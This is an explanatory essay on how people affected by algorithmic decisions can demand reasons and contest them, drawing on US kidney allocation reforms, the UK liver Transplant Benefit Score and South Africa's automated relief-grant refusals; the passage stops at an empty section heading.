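# How people affected by AI decisions can demand reasons and contest them

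## What affected people can ask of an AI decision

Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an organ, an interview or a grant. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, decide whether to release a model, when, and to whom. These decisions change the lives of people, called affected parties, who may never have used the system or signed a contract with its owner. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what affected parties can demand from the organisation behind the decision.

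In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use the example of Aisha, who wants to buy her first house but is turned down by her bank's automated system because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Aisha might ask the bank how it reached this decision, why that is an acceptable way to decide who gets a mortgage, and who can change the result.

An explanation answers "how" by describing how a decision came about. A justification answers "why is that acceptable" by giving the people affected reasons meant to show that the decision is acceptable. For example, the bank might tell Aisha that borrowers with heavy debts often default, and that it holds everyone to the same limit. When she asks who can change the result, she is moving towards contestation, which means challenging a decision, or the rule behind it, before someone who can change it. To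 do this she needs standing, the recognised right to bring a challenge. She will also want a remedy, which is what a successful challenge brings, such as a reversal, compensation or a changed rule.

Aisha could instead ask what to do differently next time. Computer scientists call this recourse, and they have studied it far more than contestation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough: Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates the two by what the applicant believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and wants to become a person who qualifies, while someone contesting the decision thinks the bank got her wrong. If the bank has entered one of Aisha's loans twice, confusing the two could lead her to pay down her debts, spending her own money to make up for the bank's mistake.

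Advice about recourse has to concern things a person can change, such as income or work experience, while a complaint of discrimination usually depends on things they can't, such as race or age. Huang and Grote point out that recourse also assumes that the bank will cooperate. A bank facing a challenge may not want the applicant to find the error.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

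Philosophers of action distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe John, who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it. This explains his act but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor and put nobody at risk. They also imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that is simple, open and sensible, except that it gives patients lower priority for driving a red sports car, so a patient who fully understood it would trust it less.

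Babic and colleagues conclude that people need justifications rather than explanations, and that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain how it works. They compare this to an appeal court, where the judge weighs the reasons the trial judge gave without investigating what actually led her to the decision.

This is a persuasive account of when to trust a system, but it goes too far for someone who wants to challenge a decision. Tom, a patient in their paper, is low in the queue for a kidney. If he learns only that the queue favours those likely to benefit most, he still can't tell whether the hospital entered his test results correctly. Appeal judges, after all, have a trial record to work from. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, ask the institution to state the norms it claims to follow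 and to supply a record that lets people check that it followed them.

### One result, the rule behind it, and the choice to use a system

Aisha's refusal is an allocation decision, which determines who receives something scarce. A deployment decision determines whether, when, to whom and under what conditions an organisation releases or uses an AI system. The bank made a deployment decision when it handed mortgage applications to an AI system, before Aisha applied. A company that gives a new model to a few chosen organisations makes both kinds of decision at once. An allocation decision normally leaves an identifiable person with a refusal, but people harmed by a deployment decision may have no refusal letter or file to inspect, which makes it harder for them to show that they have anything to challenge.

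People can also challenge either a single result or the rule that produced it. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three rules that real institutions use: give the resource to whoever is worst off now, to whoever will be best off afterwards, or to whoever gains most. Suppose that one place in a programme would raise Ann's welfare from 1 to 3 on some scale, Ben's from 4 to 8 and Cara's from 8 to 9. The first rule gives the place to Ann, the second to Cara and the third to Ben. If the institution applies its chosen rule correctly, the two people it refuses can't point to an error in their own cases, so any complaint they have is about the rule.

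### When an accurate explanation is no help

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scholars of algorithmic accountability have conflated explanation with contestation. The difference matters to Aisha because her letter could correctly give the ratio the system calculated as the reason for the refusal, and the bank could still be wrong. Its file may include a loan she repaid last year, the ratio may be a poor guide to who repays, or the bank may have had no good reason to leave such decisions to a machine. In each case, the letter would be accurate but give her no ground for a challenge.

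Faulty data is the easiest of these to correct. Many explanations are counterfactuals, statements of what would have changed the outcome, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". A single refusal has many true counterfactuals. If Aisha receives one that states the ratio she needed, she can calculate her own and see that the bank's figures are wrong. If she receives the one about income, she would only conclude that she needs a better-paid job. Huang and Grote suggest the much simpler step of showing applicants the record and asking them to confirm it.

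Suspected discrimination is harder to check. A hiring model might reject a candidate even if either her race or her sex alone were different, but accept her if both were. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every change, alone and in combination, and ten such attributes with one alternative value each produce 1,023 possibilities. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote would therefore let people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. They would limit the number of questions, because unlimited access could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactuals and transparency both create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, AI experts and officials. A case worker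 paid by the employer would do little to reduce that dependence.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat a loan decision as a threshold rule under which the bank should lend if p(x) > τ. Here x is the facts about the applicant, p(x) is the probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ is the cut-off that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. In practice the bank has only its recorded facts, which may differ from x, and a model's estimate, which may differ from p. The question is what an applicant can prove about the recorded facts or the estimate.

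Aisha can't prove much with the standard explanation tools. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises her chance of approval, which looks absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with a sound intuition can establish that the model makes an error somewhere among cases like hers, but their counterexamples show that the decision about her may still be correct. Most predictive models make some errors, so the bank could admit that its model does too and still uphold its refusal.

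They identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. An applicant can show that the recorded facts are wrong and that the model would approve the corrected file. She can bring relevant facts that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might produce drafts and a version history. Or she can point to what they call predictive multiplicity, which means that developers could have built many other equally well-supported models from the same data, and those models may disagree about her. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse Aisha and 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, provided that the facts on file are right and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

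Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think multiplicity can justify a reversal, but a 30 per cent chance of error looks more like a reason for a review, since most of the models still produce a refusal in her case. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that training extra models costs money and that opening a model to queries may expose company secrets, but reply that if an organisation can't supply such evidence, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

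All of this evidence can help people hold the bank to its own rule, but not challenge a bad rule. In 2019 a study in *Science* examined software from the health company Optum that hospitals were using to manage the care of more than 200 million patients. The software used health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that the software gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients, although race was not among its inputs. A Black patient who asked about her score could have received an accurate answer about her predicted costs, but the fault showed up only when researchers compared large numbers of patients.

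An explanation also does not address the choice to use a system. Babic and colleagues discuss a model from Stanford University that predicts whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. A doctor could fully explain such a prediction without addressing whether anyone should share it with the patient.

### Paying people, or answering them

The benefit-distribution approach responds to the claims of people who lose out by giving them a fair share of the gains or compensation for their losses. A bank might put part of what it saves through automation into a fund for the applicants it turns down, and an AI company might pay part of its profits to the public. Compensation can also be the remedy after a successful challenge, but under this approach people can receive it without winning a challenge or showing that the decision was mistaken, and the decision stands. Philosophers disagree about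 whether a payment can take the place of reasons.

A justification procedure is a set process in which a decision-maker must give reasons for a decision, hear objections and answer them, and in which someone can make the decision-maker change course. An influential model from health care is called accountability for reasonableness. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed it in a 1997 article on fair limits to health care, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*.

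They started from disagreements that further argument seemed unlikely to resolve. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) describes how some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing health care, but critics found the principles too general and unclear to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* gives an example of a question such principles leave open. People may agree that the sickest deserve some priority, but disagree about how much when healthier patients would gain far more from the same treatment. People who can't agree on the answer may still be able to agree on a fair way to reach one.

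Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions. Decision-makers must make the grounds for their decisions public. The people with a stake in the matter must be able to agree that those grounds are relevant. New evidence and arguments must be able to change a decision, and Daniels adds that the people it affects should have a way to appeal. Finally, someone must enforce the other conditions. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes enforcement as either voluntary or public regulation, which is lenient because an organisation that policed itself could claim to comply.

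The process is supposed to make a decision legitimate, not necessarily right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares it to a fair trial, whose verdict of "not guilty" people can accept even if they think the defendant did it. There are limits on what a fair process may decide. For example, a committee that discriminated by race could not defend the outcome by pointing to its procedures. Daniels and Sabin reported that by 2008 the health systems of Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden, and parts of the American system, were explicitly applying the framework.

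This approach will be harder to apply to AI. Daniels says that a committee can work out its principles case by case. An allocation formula leaves much less room for this because someone has to set the weights before the first case arrives, so being able to revise them later matters more. The relevance condition also assumes a common purpose, in this case meeting a population's health needs fairly. A private company and the people it turns away may not share such a purpose, which would make it far less clear which reasons count as relevant.

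### Four questions for any AI decision

Based on the conditions, people can still ask four questions about any of these decisions, whoever makes them. Did the decision-maker give reasons? Who had standing to challenge the decision? Who reviewed the challenge? What remedy followed?

Publicity and relevance together are the basis for asking about the reasons for a decision. A published formula is not enough, because it shows how the decision-maker ranks people without showing why that ranking is acceptable. The reasons also have to reach people outside the group that makes the decision. Daniels makes this point about a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies. Committee members valued openness among themselves, but the study did not report whether everyone affected learned the rationale.

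A right to appeal an AI decision needs to specify who can use it. *How AI can learn from the law* would let patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and anyone else affected appeal medical AI decisions. European data protection law gives the right to contest certain fully automated decisions only to the individual the decision concerns. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that when harms affect the wider public, accountability policies would have to give the public adequate standing in court and a chance to contest the documents a developer produces.

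Who reviews a decision matters because an organisation that checks its own work has reasons to find nothing wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for "a credible second look", with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Abiri doubts that good performance can replace these safeguards. People may reject the authority of a system that works well if they see no rightful basis for its power over them.

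Abiri wants remedies to fix "both outcomes and rules". In Aisha's case, if the bank had an old loan on file, correcting the record and running her application again may be enough. But if the bank's formula miscalculates the ratio, approving her mortgage settles only her complaint. The same mistake remains in the file of every other applicant the bank turned down, and most of them don't know there is anything to contest.

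## Kidneys and livers: patients and formulas that maximise years of life

The organisations that share out donated kidneys in the United States have to consult patients about the formula they use, whereas a bank can rewrite its lending formula without asking the people it turns down. Between 2003 and 2014, patients helped defeat a kidney formula that would have put saving years of life above everything else.

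When the researcher David Robinson gave a talk on this history, more than 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and a national computer program was arranging about 15,000 transplants a year. The program, which people call a waiting list, takes into account medical facts, distance and judgements about fairness as well as time spent waiting.

People had to make those judgements before software existed. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had four dialysis machines, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided which patients were medically suitable, and a committee of lay people chose among those patients. The committee seems to have preferred men with an income and a family to support, and the public thought its choices were too ad hoc. Robinson still finds something honest in the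 arrangement, because it left the ethical choice to the community instead of hiding it inside a technical one.

In the early 1980s a new drug made it possible to transplant organs between strangers, and in 1984 Congress called for a national computer system to match organs with patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules. Transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on its board. The network also publishes its formula, invites comments on changes and releases yearly figures on who gets a transplant. On paper, these arrangements largely meet the conditions that Daniels and Sabin set for rationing health care.

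Openness did not make the formula fair or easy to follow. At first it gave a lot of weight to how well proteins in the kidney matched the patient's immune system, which helps a transplant last. Good matches are more common between people of the same race. Kidney failure is about three times as common among African Americans as among white Americans, but the racial mix of donors resembles that of the whole population, so a rule that looked purely medical put Black patients at a disadvantage. Planners gradually gave matching less weight. In 2003 the formula was still wasting kidneys. An old patient might receive a young donor's kidney that would outlast him, while a young patient might receive an old one and later need another transplant.

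### Counting the years a kidney adds

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit organisation that runs the matching program, began to rewrite the formula in 2003, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The first serious proposal was called life years from transplant, or LYFT. For each patient who could use a given kidney, the program would calculate:

LYFT = expected years of life with the transplant − expected years of life without it

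The patient with the highest result would come first. This is the third rule Das describes, which gives the resource to whoever gains most from it.

Suppose Maya is 28 and Frank is 56. Doctors expect Maya to live another 35 years with the kidney or 15 on dialysis, and Frank to live 14 years with it or 6 without it. Maya's score is 35 − 15 = 20 and Frank's is 14 − 6 = 8, so the kidney goes to Maya, although Frank would die much sooner without it. Giving it to Frank would save 12 fewer years of life.

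The result looks reasonable for these two patients, but the example doesn't show how the rule would affect the whole country. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate non-profit that analyses the system's data, ran a simulation of this. It found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would roughly triple, while the share going to people over fifty would fall by about half. No patient could have discovered this from an explanation of her own score. The registry also ran the simulation before anyone had missed out on a kidney under the new rule, whereas researchers found the fault in Optum's software only after hospitals had been using it on patients.

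In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, patients and donors met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the proposal. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, was the first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate. He and his daughters had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He argued that LYFT would penalise him for having looked after himself, because he would be older by the time he needed a transplant.

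The same could happen to Frank. If he had ignored his doctors and lost his kidneys at 40, a transplant might have added 16 years to his life. By keeping them going until he was 56, he has halved his score. Grawe's objection is to the rule rather than to any mistake in the calculation, and it applies to everyone whose illness develops slowly. Supporters of LYFT could reply that Maya also has a complaint if she loses 20 years of life so that Frank can gain 8. This is part of the old dispute between total benefit and the claims of individuals.

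It is hard to say how much Grawe's speech achieved. Robinson reports that planners gave up the purely benefit-based formula after the Dallas meeting, but also that the committees rejected it because of the simulation's clear figures on age. Stanford HAI dates one version of LYFT to 2008, so the idea lasted at least several months after the meeting. Most likely, Grawe gave people a reason to care about the age effect, and the registry showed them how large it was.

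### The rule that replaced it

The next proposal, known as 20/80, would leave everyone's chance of getting a kidney about the same but change which kidney each person got. The youngest and healthiest 20 per cent of kidneys would go to the youngest and healthiest 20 per cent of patients. The program would distribute the other 80 per cent by age, with no more than 15 years between donor and recipient.

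The 20/80 proposal was much easier to understand than LYFT, but the government objected that it broke the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The proposal was vulnerable partly because it openly put age into the rule itself. LYFT would have moved far more kidneys away from older people, but through predictions of survival.

The final version took effect on 4 December 2014, and accounts of it differ. Stanford HAI reports that it gave out the youngest fifth of kidneys by waiting time and matched the oldest fifth by age. In Robinson's account, planners dropped age-matching for the lower 80 per cent of kidneys and went back mostly to waiting time, with a separate order of priority for each of four grades. The best fifth would then go first to the patients with the longest expected survival. *Access to Transplantation and Transplant Outcome Measures (ATTOM)*,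 the plan for a British study of transplant patients, supports Robinson's version, because it describes the American procedure as taking account of a patient's estimated survival after the transplant and the quality of the donor's kidney.

Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, quotes the official policy for adults, which counts waiting time from the earliest of three dates: the date a patient joined the list, if her kidney function was already at or below 20 millilitres a minute; the date after joining when it fell to that level; or the date she started regular dialysis. A patient who spent four years on dialysis before joining the list therefore starts with four years of credit, rather than none as under the old rule.

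This helped people with poor access to health care, who tend to join the list late. Robinson reports that the gap between racial groups' monthly chances of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014.

Robinson's book on the redesign, *Voices in the Code*, finds much to criticise in the process as well as much to admire. One drawback was that it took a decade. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, points out that a far worse system stayed in place throughout.

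### A lawsuit over lung zones

In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the network's geographic zones, which the redesign had barely changed. The network offered organs first to patients in the donor's zone. If a donor died just across the river in New Jersey, the lung could go to someone farther away in that state who needed it less than Holman did.

In less than a week, the network replaced the zones for lungs with circles around each donor's hospital. Robinson says the courts forced it to act within days. Stanford HAI puts less emphasis on the courts and says UNOS recognised the system's flaws and redrew the boundaries.

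Geography mattered for kidneys too. The registry had compared factors that should not affect a patient's chance of a kidney, such as education and ethnicity, and found that the donor zone made the largest difference. The median wait in some groups of states was more than twice as long as in others. Robinson read thousands of pages of records and interviewed people who took part in the redesign, and found that they had hardly discussed geography. Nobody had the political will to reopen the question, and many transplant centres preferred the existing arrangement.

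Holman could take a specific injury to someone with the power to give an order, while Grawe could only try to persuade. But a case that moves in days leaves little time to hear from the people who will lose under the new rule, such as patients in New Jersey who had been first in line for local lungs. Ten years of consultation gave such people plenty of chances to speak, but still overlooked the map.

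Neither route did much for people who were never on the list, since changing its order doesn't help them. Many patients with poor access to health care could benefit from a kidney but never see a doctor who registers them.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The test that determines when a patient's waiting time begins was also flawed. Hospitals usually estimate kidney function from a blood test, and for many years the equations they used included an adjustment for race. This raised the estimate for Black patients, making their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. A Black patient whose estimate was 19 without the adjustment and 22 with it had to get sicker before her waiting time could begin.

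The network banned race-based equations from its rules on 27 July 2022. On 5 January 2023 it ordered every kidney programme to tell its patients about the change within a year, find the Black candidates who had lost waiting time under the old equations, apply to have that time restored and confirm that it had finished.

Progress was slow at first. By July 2023 only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that they had finished, Howell reports, although hospitals had completed 6,103 corrections by then. A quarter of the corrected registrations gained more than 2.8 years, and the largest correction was 16.4 years. By the same date, 491 of these candidates had received a kidney from a deceased donor.

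A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported by HealthDay (2026), found that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each and a total of 51,061 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate among other candidates did not rise significantly, and it later declined at the same pace. Since the two groups' trends differed only in the initial rise, the policy is a plausible cause of it. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because deaths on the list fell in every group after the 2022 ban, including a fall from 4.99 to 4.42 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates.

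A total of 21,119 patients received credit, but without knowing how many were eligible, we can't tell what share of eligible patients hospitals never reached. About 56,000 of the 181,314 candidates in the study were Black, but not all of them had lost time because of the old equations. The correction also applied only to people on the list, so it came too late for anyone who had died waiting or had never joined because of a misleading test result.

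Even so, this is an unusually good remedy for a faulty rule. In Aisha's case, correcting one file would have left the same error in everyone else's. Here the network made hospitals search for the patients it had wronged, and those patients did not have to discover the error or prove anything. But they had to rely on the hospital, because they couldn't apply for the credit themselves.

### The British liver score

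In March 2018 the United Kingdom adopted a benefit-maximising formula for livers, of the general kind that American planners had rejected for kidneys. Until then, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe, livers went to transplant centres according to geographic zones, and doctors at each centre chose a patient by need. Under the new National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS), a computer ranks patients across the country whenever a suitable liver becomes available.

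The British Liver Trust, a charity, sets out three aims the scheme could have had. Allocating by need puts the sickest patients first, so fewer people die waiting, but some of those patients will not live long after the operation. Allocating by utility favours those who will live longest with the new liver and leaves the sickest to wait. Allocating by benefit combines the two by favouring those who will gain the most extra life.

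In November 2013, a working group began comparing ways of offering livers, with instructions to find the one that led to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later, the group recommended offering livers according to benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation, this rule had reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life across the population.

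The result is the Transplant Benefit Score, which has the same form as LYFT. The program predicts how long a patient will survive with the liver on offer and how long she will survive without a transplant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of disease, several blood tests, kidney support and previous abdominal surgery, and four of the 16 apply only to patients with liver cancer. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. Other descriptions give a total of 28 facts. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, for example, lists 21 about the patient and 7 about the donor.

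The score depends on the donor as well as the patient, so it changes with every liver. The program leaves out patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, ranks the rest to five decimal places and offers the liver to the person at the top.

The survival predictions do not suit some patients' conditions, such as severe itching that makes normal life impossible. Each time a liver is to be offered to non-urgent patients, the program gives it a 10 per cent chance of going to a separate list for this group, ranked by waiting time. The 10 per cent reflects the group's share of new patients.

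The score covers only livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a local centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Urgent cases and most children also have separate routes. Excluding the first wave of the pandemic, about 2,400 (a little over a third) of the 6,623 livers that British hospitals transplanted from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025 went to patients whom the score had picked out by name.

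Narayanan and colleagues call the score AI because it came from fitting a model to data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work out in their heads. The method is regression, a standard statistical technique much simpler than the systems most people now call AI.

### Why younger patients score lower

LYFT favoured the young, as a formula that maximises years of life ought to. The British score favours older patients because the service that built it had good data for only five years after a transplant, and so counted only the first five years of survival. A 30-year-old who would live another forty years with a new liver can get credit for five at most, the same as a 64-year-old who would live another fifteen.

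Researchers applied the formula to 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023, using synthetic data to fill in missing details. For patients aged 60 or over, the median prediction was 1,599 days of life with a transplant and 263 days without one. For patients aged 25 to 49, it was 1,573 days with a transplant and 861 without. The median score was 1,317 for the older group, nearly twice the younger group's 706.

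The two groups' predicted survival differs by only 26 days with a transplant, but by almost 600 days without one. Because of the five-year limit, nearly everyone appears to do about equally well after the operation, so predicted survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was designed to measure benefit.

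The older and younger patients in Edinburgh did not differ on three standard measures of how sick a liver patient is, which rely mainly on blood tests. Yet an older patient could reach a score that made an offer likely while still below the normal threshold for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. Putting the people closest to death first is a respectable rule, but it justifies this outcome only if older people really do die much sooner than younger people with the same test results. The formula may exaggerate the effect of age, because its predictions come from only a few years of follow-up of people on the waiting list, who are not a random sample.

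In 2015 a patient group warned the service that a five-year limit would understate what younger people gain, and that they would lose years in which others build careers and families. The service launched the score with the limit in place and kept it when it revised the formula in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues found clear signs of the problem in simulations from before the launch. Grawe had made a similar objection in Dallas, but to people who had figures on age in front of them and would soon have to defend those figures.

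The 2022 revision dealt with a different fault. The formula had predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without it, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The service had built separate models for the two groups from separate sources of data, so the error became visible only when researchers ran the same patients through both. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) argued for greater transparency in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

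### Fewer deaths on the list

The strongest evidence for the score is that fewer people have died waiting. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the non-urgent list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The figure fell to 6 per cent in the scheme's first year, rose to 12 per cent during the pandemic year of 2020–21 and has since settled at 8 or 9 per cent. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

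Death rates on the waiting list also evened out across ages as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Abandoning the score to help younger patients might therefore lead to more deaths among older ones, who are also affected by the decision even if they had no reason to protest.

The improvement has continued although transplants have become harder to get. The share of adults who had a transplant within a year of joining the list fell from 71 per cent in 2016–17 to 61 per cent in 2023–24, and the share still waiting after a year rose from 14 to 26 per cent. If deaths fell while fewer people received livers quickly, the ranking may well be giving priority to patients who can't wait. The score's effect is hard to isolate because the country began sharing livers nationally the day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of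 need together explain the gain.

TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Death counts don't measure how ill people become while they wait. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, had become too ill to work or do anything except sleep on the sofa.

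### Appeals that cannot change a score

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation. Her liver doctors knew little about the formula, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually discovered the effect of age by entering different details into a web app, built by a surgeon and his team, and seeing how the score changed. No doctor could override the result, and patients had no way to appeal it.

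In that investigation the liver specialist Palak Trivedi said that no one under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The service replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and that another 285 had received them by other routes. These figures show that Trivedi overstated the problem, since young people do get livers through the score. They don't show whether the ranking is fair to young people, because they leave out how many were waiting and how sick they were.

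Patients may also need to challenge ordinary mistakes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains that centres must send in up-to-date test results for the ranking to be accurate. A patient who can't see her score can't tell that her centre forgot to send them. In September 2019 an untested software change altered how many patients appeared in the rankings, and the service took eight days to remove it.

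The United Kingdom has had a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants since January 2011, but it decides only who may join the waiting list, not their scores. Doctors at one of the seven transplant centres bring the case for a patient who does not meet the standard criteria. Each of the other six centres has one vote, and four votes in favour are enough. The panel normally decides non-urgent cases within five working days. In the most urgent cases, the centres have 12 hours to respond.

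Between 2011 and 2020, doctors brought 149 appeals, and the panel approved 128 of them. For adults, it approved 52 of the 56 most urgent requests and 66 of the other 83. Most of the refusals involved cancer. Of the 118 adults approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90 per cent of those were still alive five years later. The other 23 never received one, most often because they became too ill while waiting. Approval puts a patient on the list but doesn't move her up it, and her place there still depends on a score she has no right to contest.

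The panel works quickly, gives each case to doctors from other hospitals and has often approved appeals. But it handles only about 15 cases a year, and a patient whose doctors decline to appeal cannot reach it. The panel can approve a patient whose quality of life is very poor and likely to improve with a transplant, even if she is not close to death. This is particularly relevant to the dispute about scores because the score is based only on survival.

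American liver patients have a route that Meredith lacked. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes a board that hears requests for a different score when a transplant programme believes the calculated score understates a patient's urgency. The programme has to make the request there too, but a successful request changes the patient's place in the ranking.

### The 2025 review

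The British service opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients, families and clinicians for their views. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, collected 103 signatures in a week that April. The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. They asked the service to publish the calculation in a form people could understand and submit it to peer review. They also asked it to reconsider the weight given to age, count quality of life while waiting, and keep patients involved in monitoring the scheme.

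In September the service presented draft recommendations that met many of their demands. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties, welcomed most of the draft. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes proposals for a score based on need, with quality of life among its measures, and for no longer using age as an unadjusted factor. Patients would also get a calculator for their own scores and an appeals process for priority. The charity considers the calculator a precondition for appeals, because patients can hardly contest scores they can't see.

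Some of this will be difficult because doctors have no validated way of measuring quality of life across different liver diseases. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that formulas which adjust years of life for quality can give disabled people lower priority. The patients' proposal should carry less of that risk, because it would treat poor quality of life while waiting as a sign of need, whereas those formulas treat poor quality of life after treatment as a smaller benefit. On age, Narayanan and colleagues would prefer better data, or an explicit limit on how far the ages of recipients may drift from what society considers fair. They think deleting age from the formula is easier to defend to the public but often fails to remove the bias, because other facts about a patient can stand in for age.

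The new appeals process would also need someone to run it. The transplant service built the score and reviewed it, and its medical director and senior managers have the final say on what changes. Doug Thorburn, whom the service thanked along with the review committee for completing the work, co-wrote the study that assessed the scheme's first two years. It makes sense for people who know a system well to review it, but patients who distrust the score could reasonably ask for someone with less of a stake in it.

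The more immediate worry is whether anything will change. PSC Support complained that after more than five years the service had still not made changes it had agreed to, and asked it to finish those before or alongside any redesign. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adult patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the turn of the year the review was complete and the work had moved on to putting it into practice. Lisa Mumford leads that work with Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who had criticised the score in *The Lancet*.

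## South Africa's relief grant: a court challenge to automated refusals

Unlike British liver patients, who cannot appeal against their scores, South Africans who were refused a poverty grant by an automated system could appeal, but they couldn't present new evidence. In 2023 two organisations challenged the whole system in court. They won in January 2025, but the government appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in late November 2026.

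The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for people aged 18 to 59. Howson, Baduza and colleagues write in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (2025) that it is the only grant able-bodied adults of working age can receive without having paid into a fund. The South African Social Security Agency runs the grant, which started at R350 a month and rose to R370 (about US$23) in April 2024.

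### Adding up deposits

In April 2022 new regulations set an income limit and required people to apply online. Judge Twala's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the agency checked whether applicants were poor enough to qualify. Applicants made a declaration and answered a questionnaire. The agency then compared their details with government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and asked banks how much money had come into the applicants' accounts. If the databases and the bank disagreed, the bank's answer prevailed.

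Since August 2022 the bank check has followed this rule:

refuse if total deposits in the month > R624

The rule counts money coming into an account regardless of its source or purpose. Suppose Lindiwe borrows R650 and sends it to her mother for medicine. Both accounts show R650 coming in, so both women fail the check, although the household received the money only once and has to pay it back. A street trader who takes in R900 one month and nothing in the next two would fail in the first month, although she averages R300 a month.

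These income checks applied a simple fixed rule and used no machine learning, so the refusals can't be blamed on a model too complex to explain. The legal scholar Gaffley argues that the case still bears on AI, because many decision-making AI systems are likely to include similar automated steps. The main fault was that officials treated money received as a measure of whether people could support themselves, a stand-in as poor as the health care costs in Optum's software. The same fault could occur in a far more advanced system.

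### A friend's money

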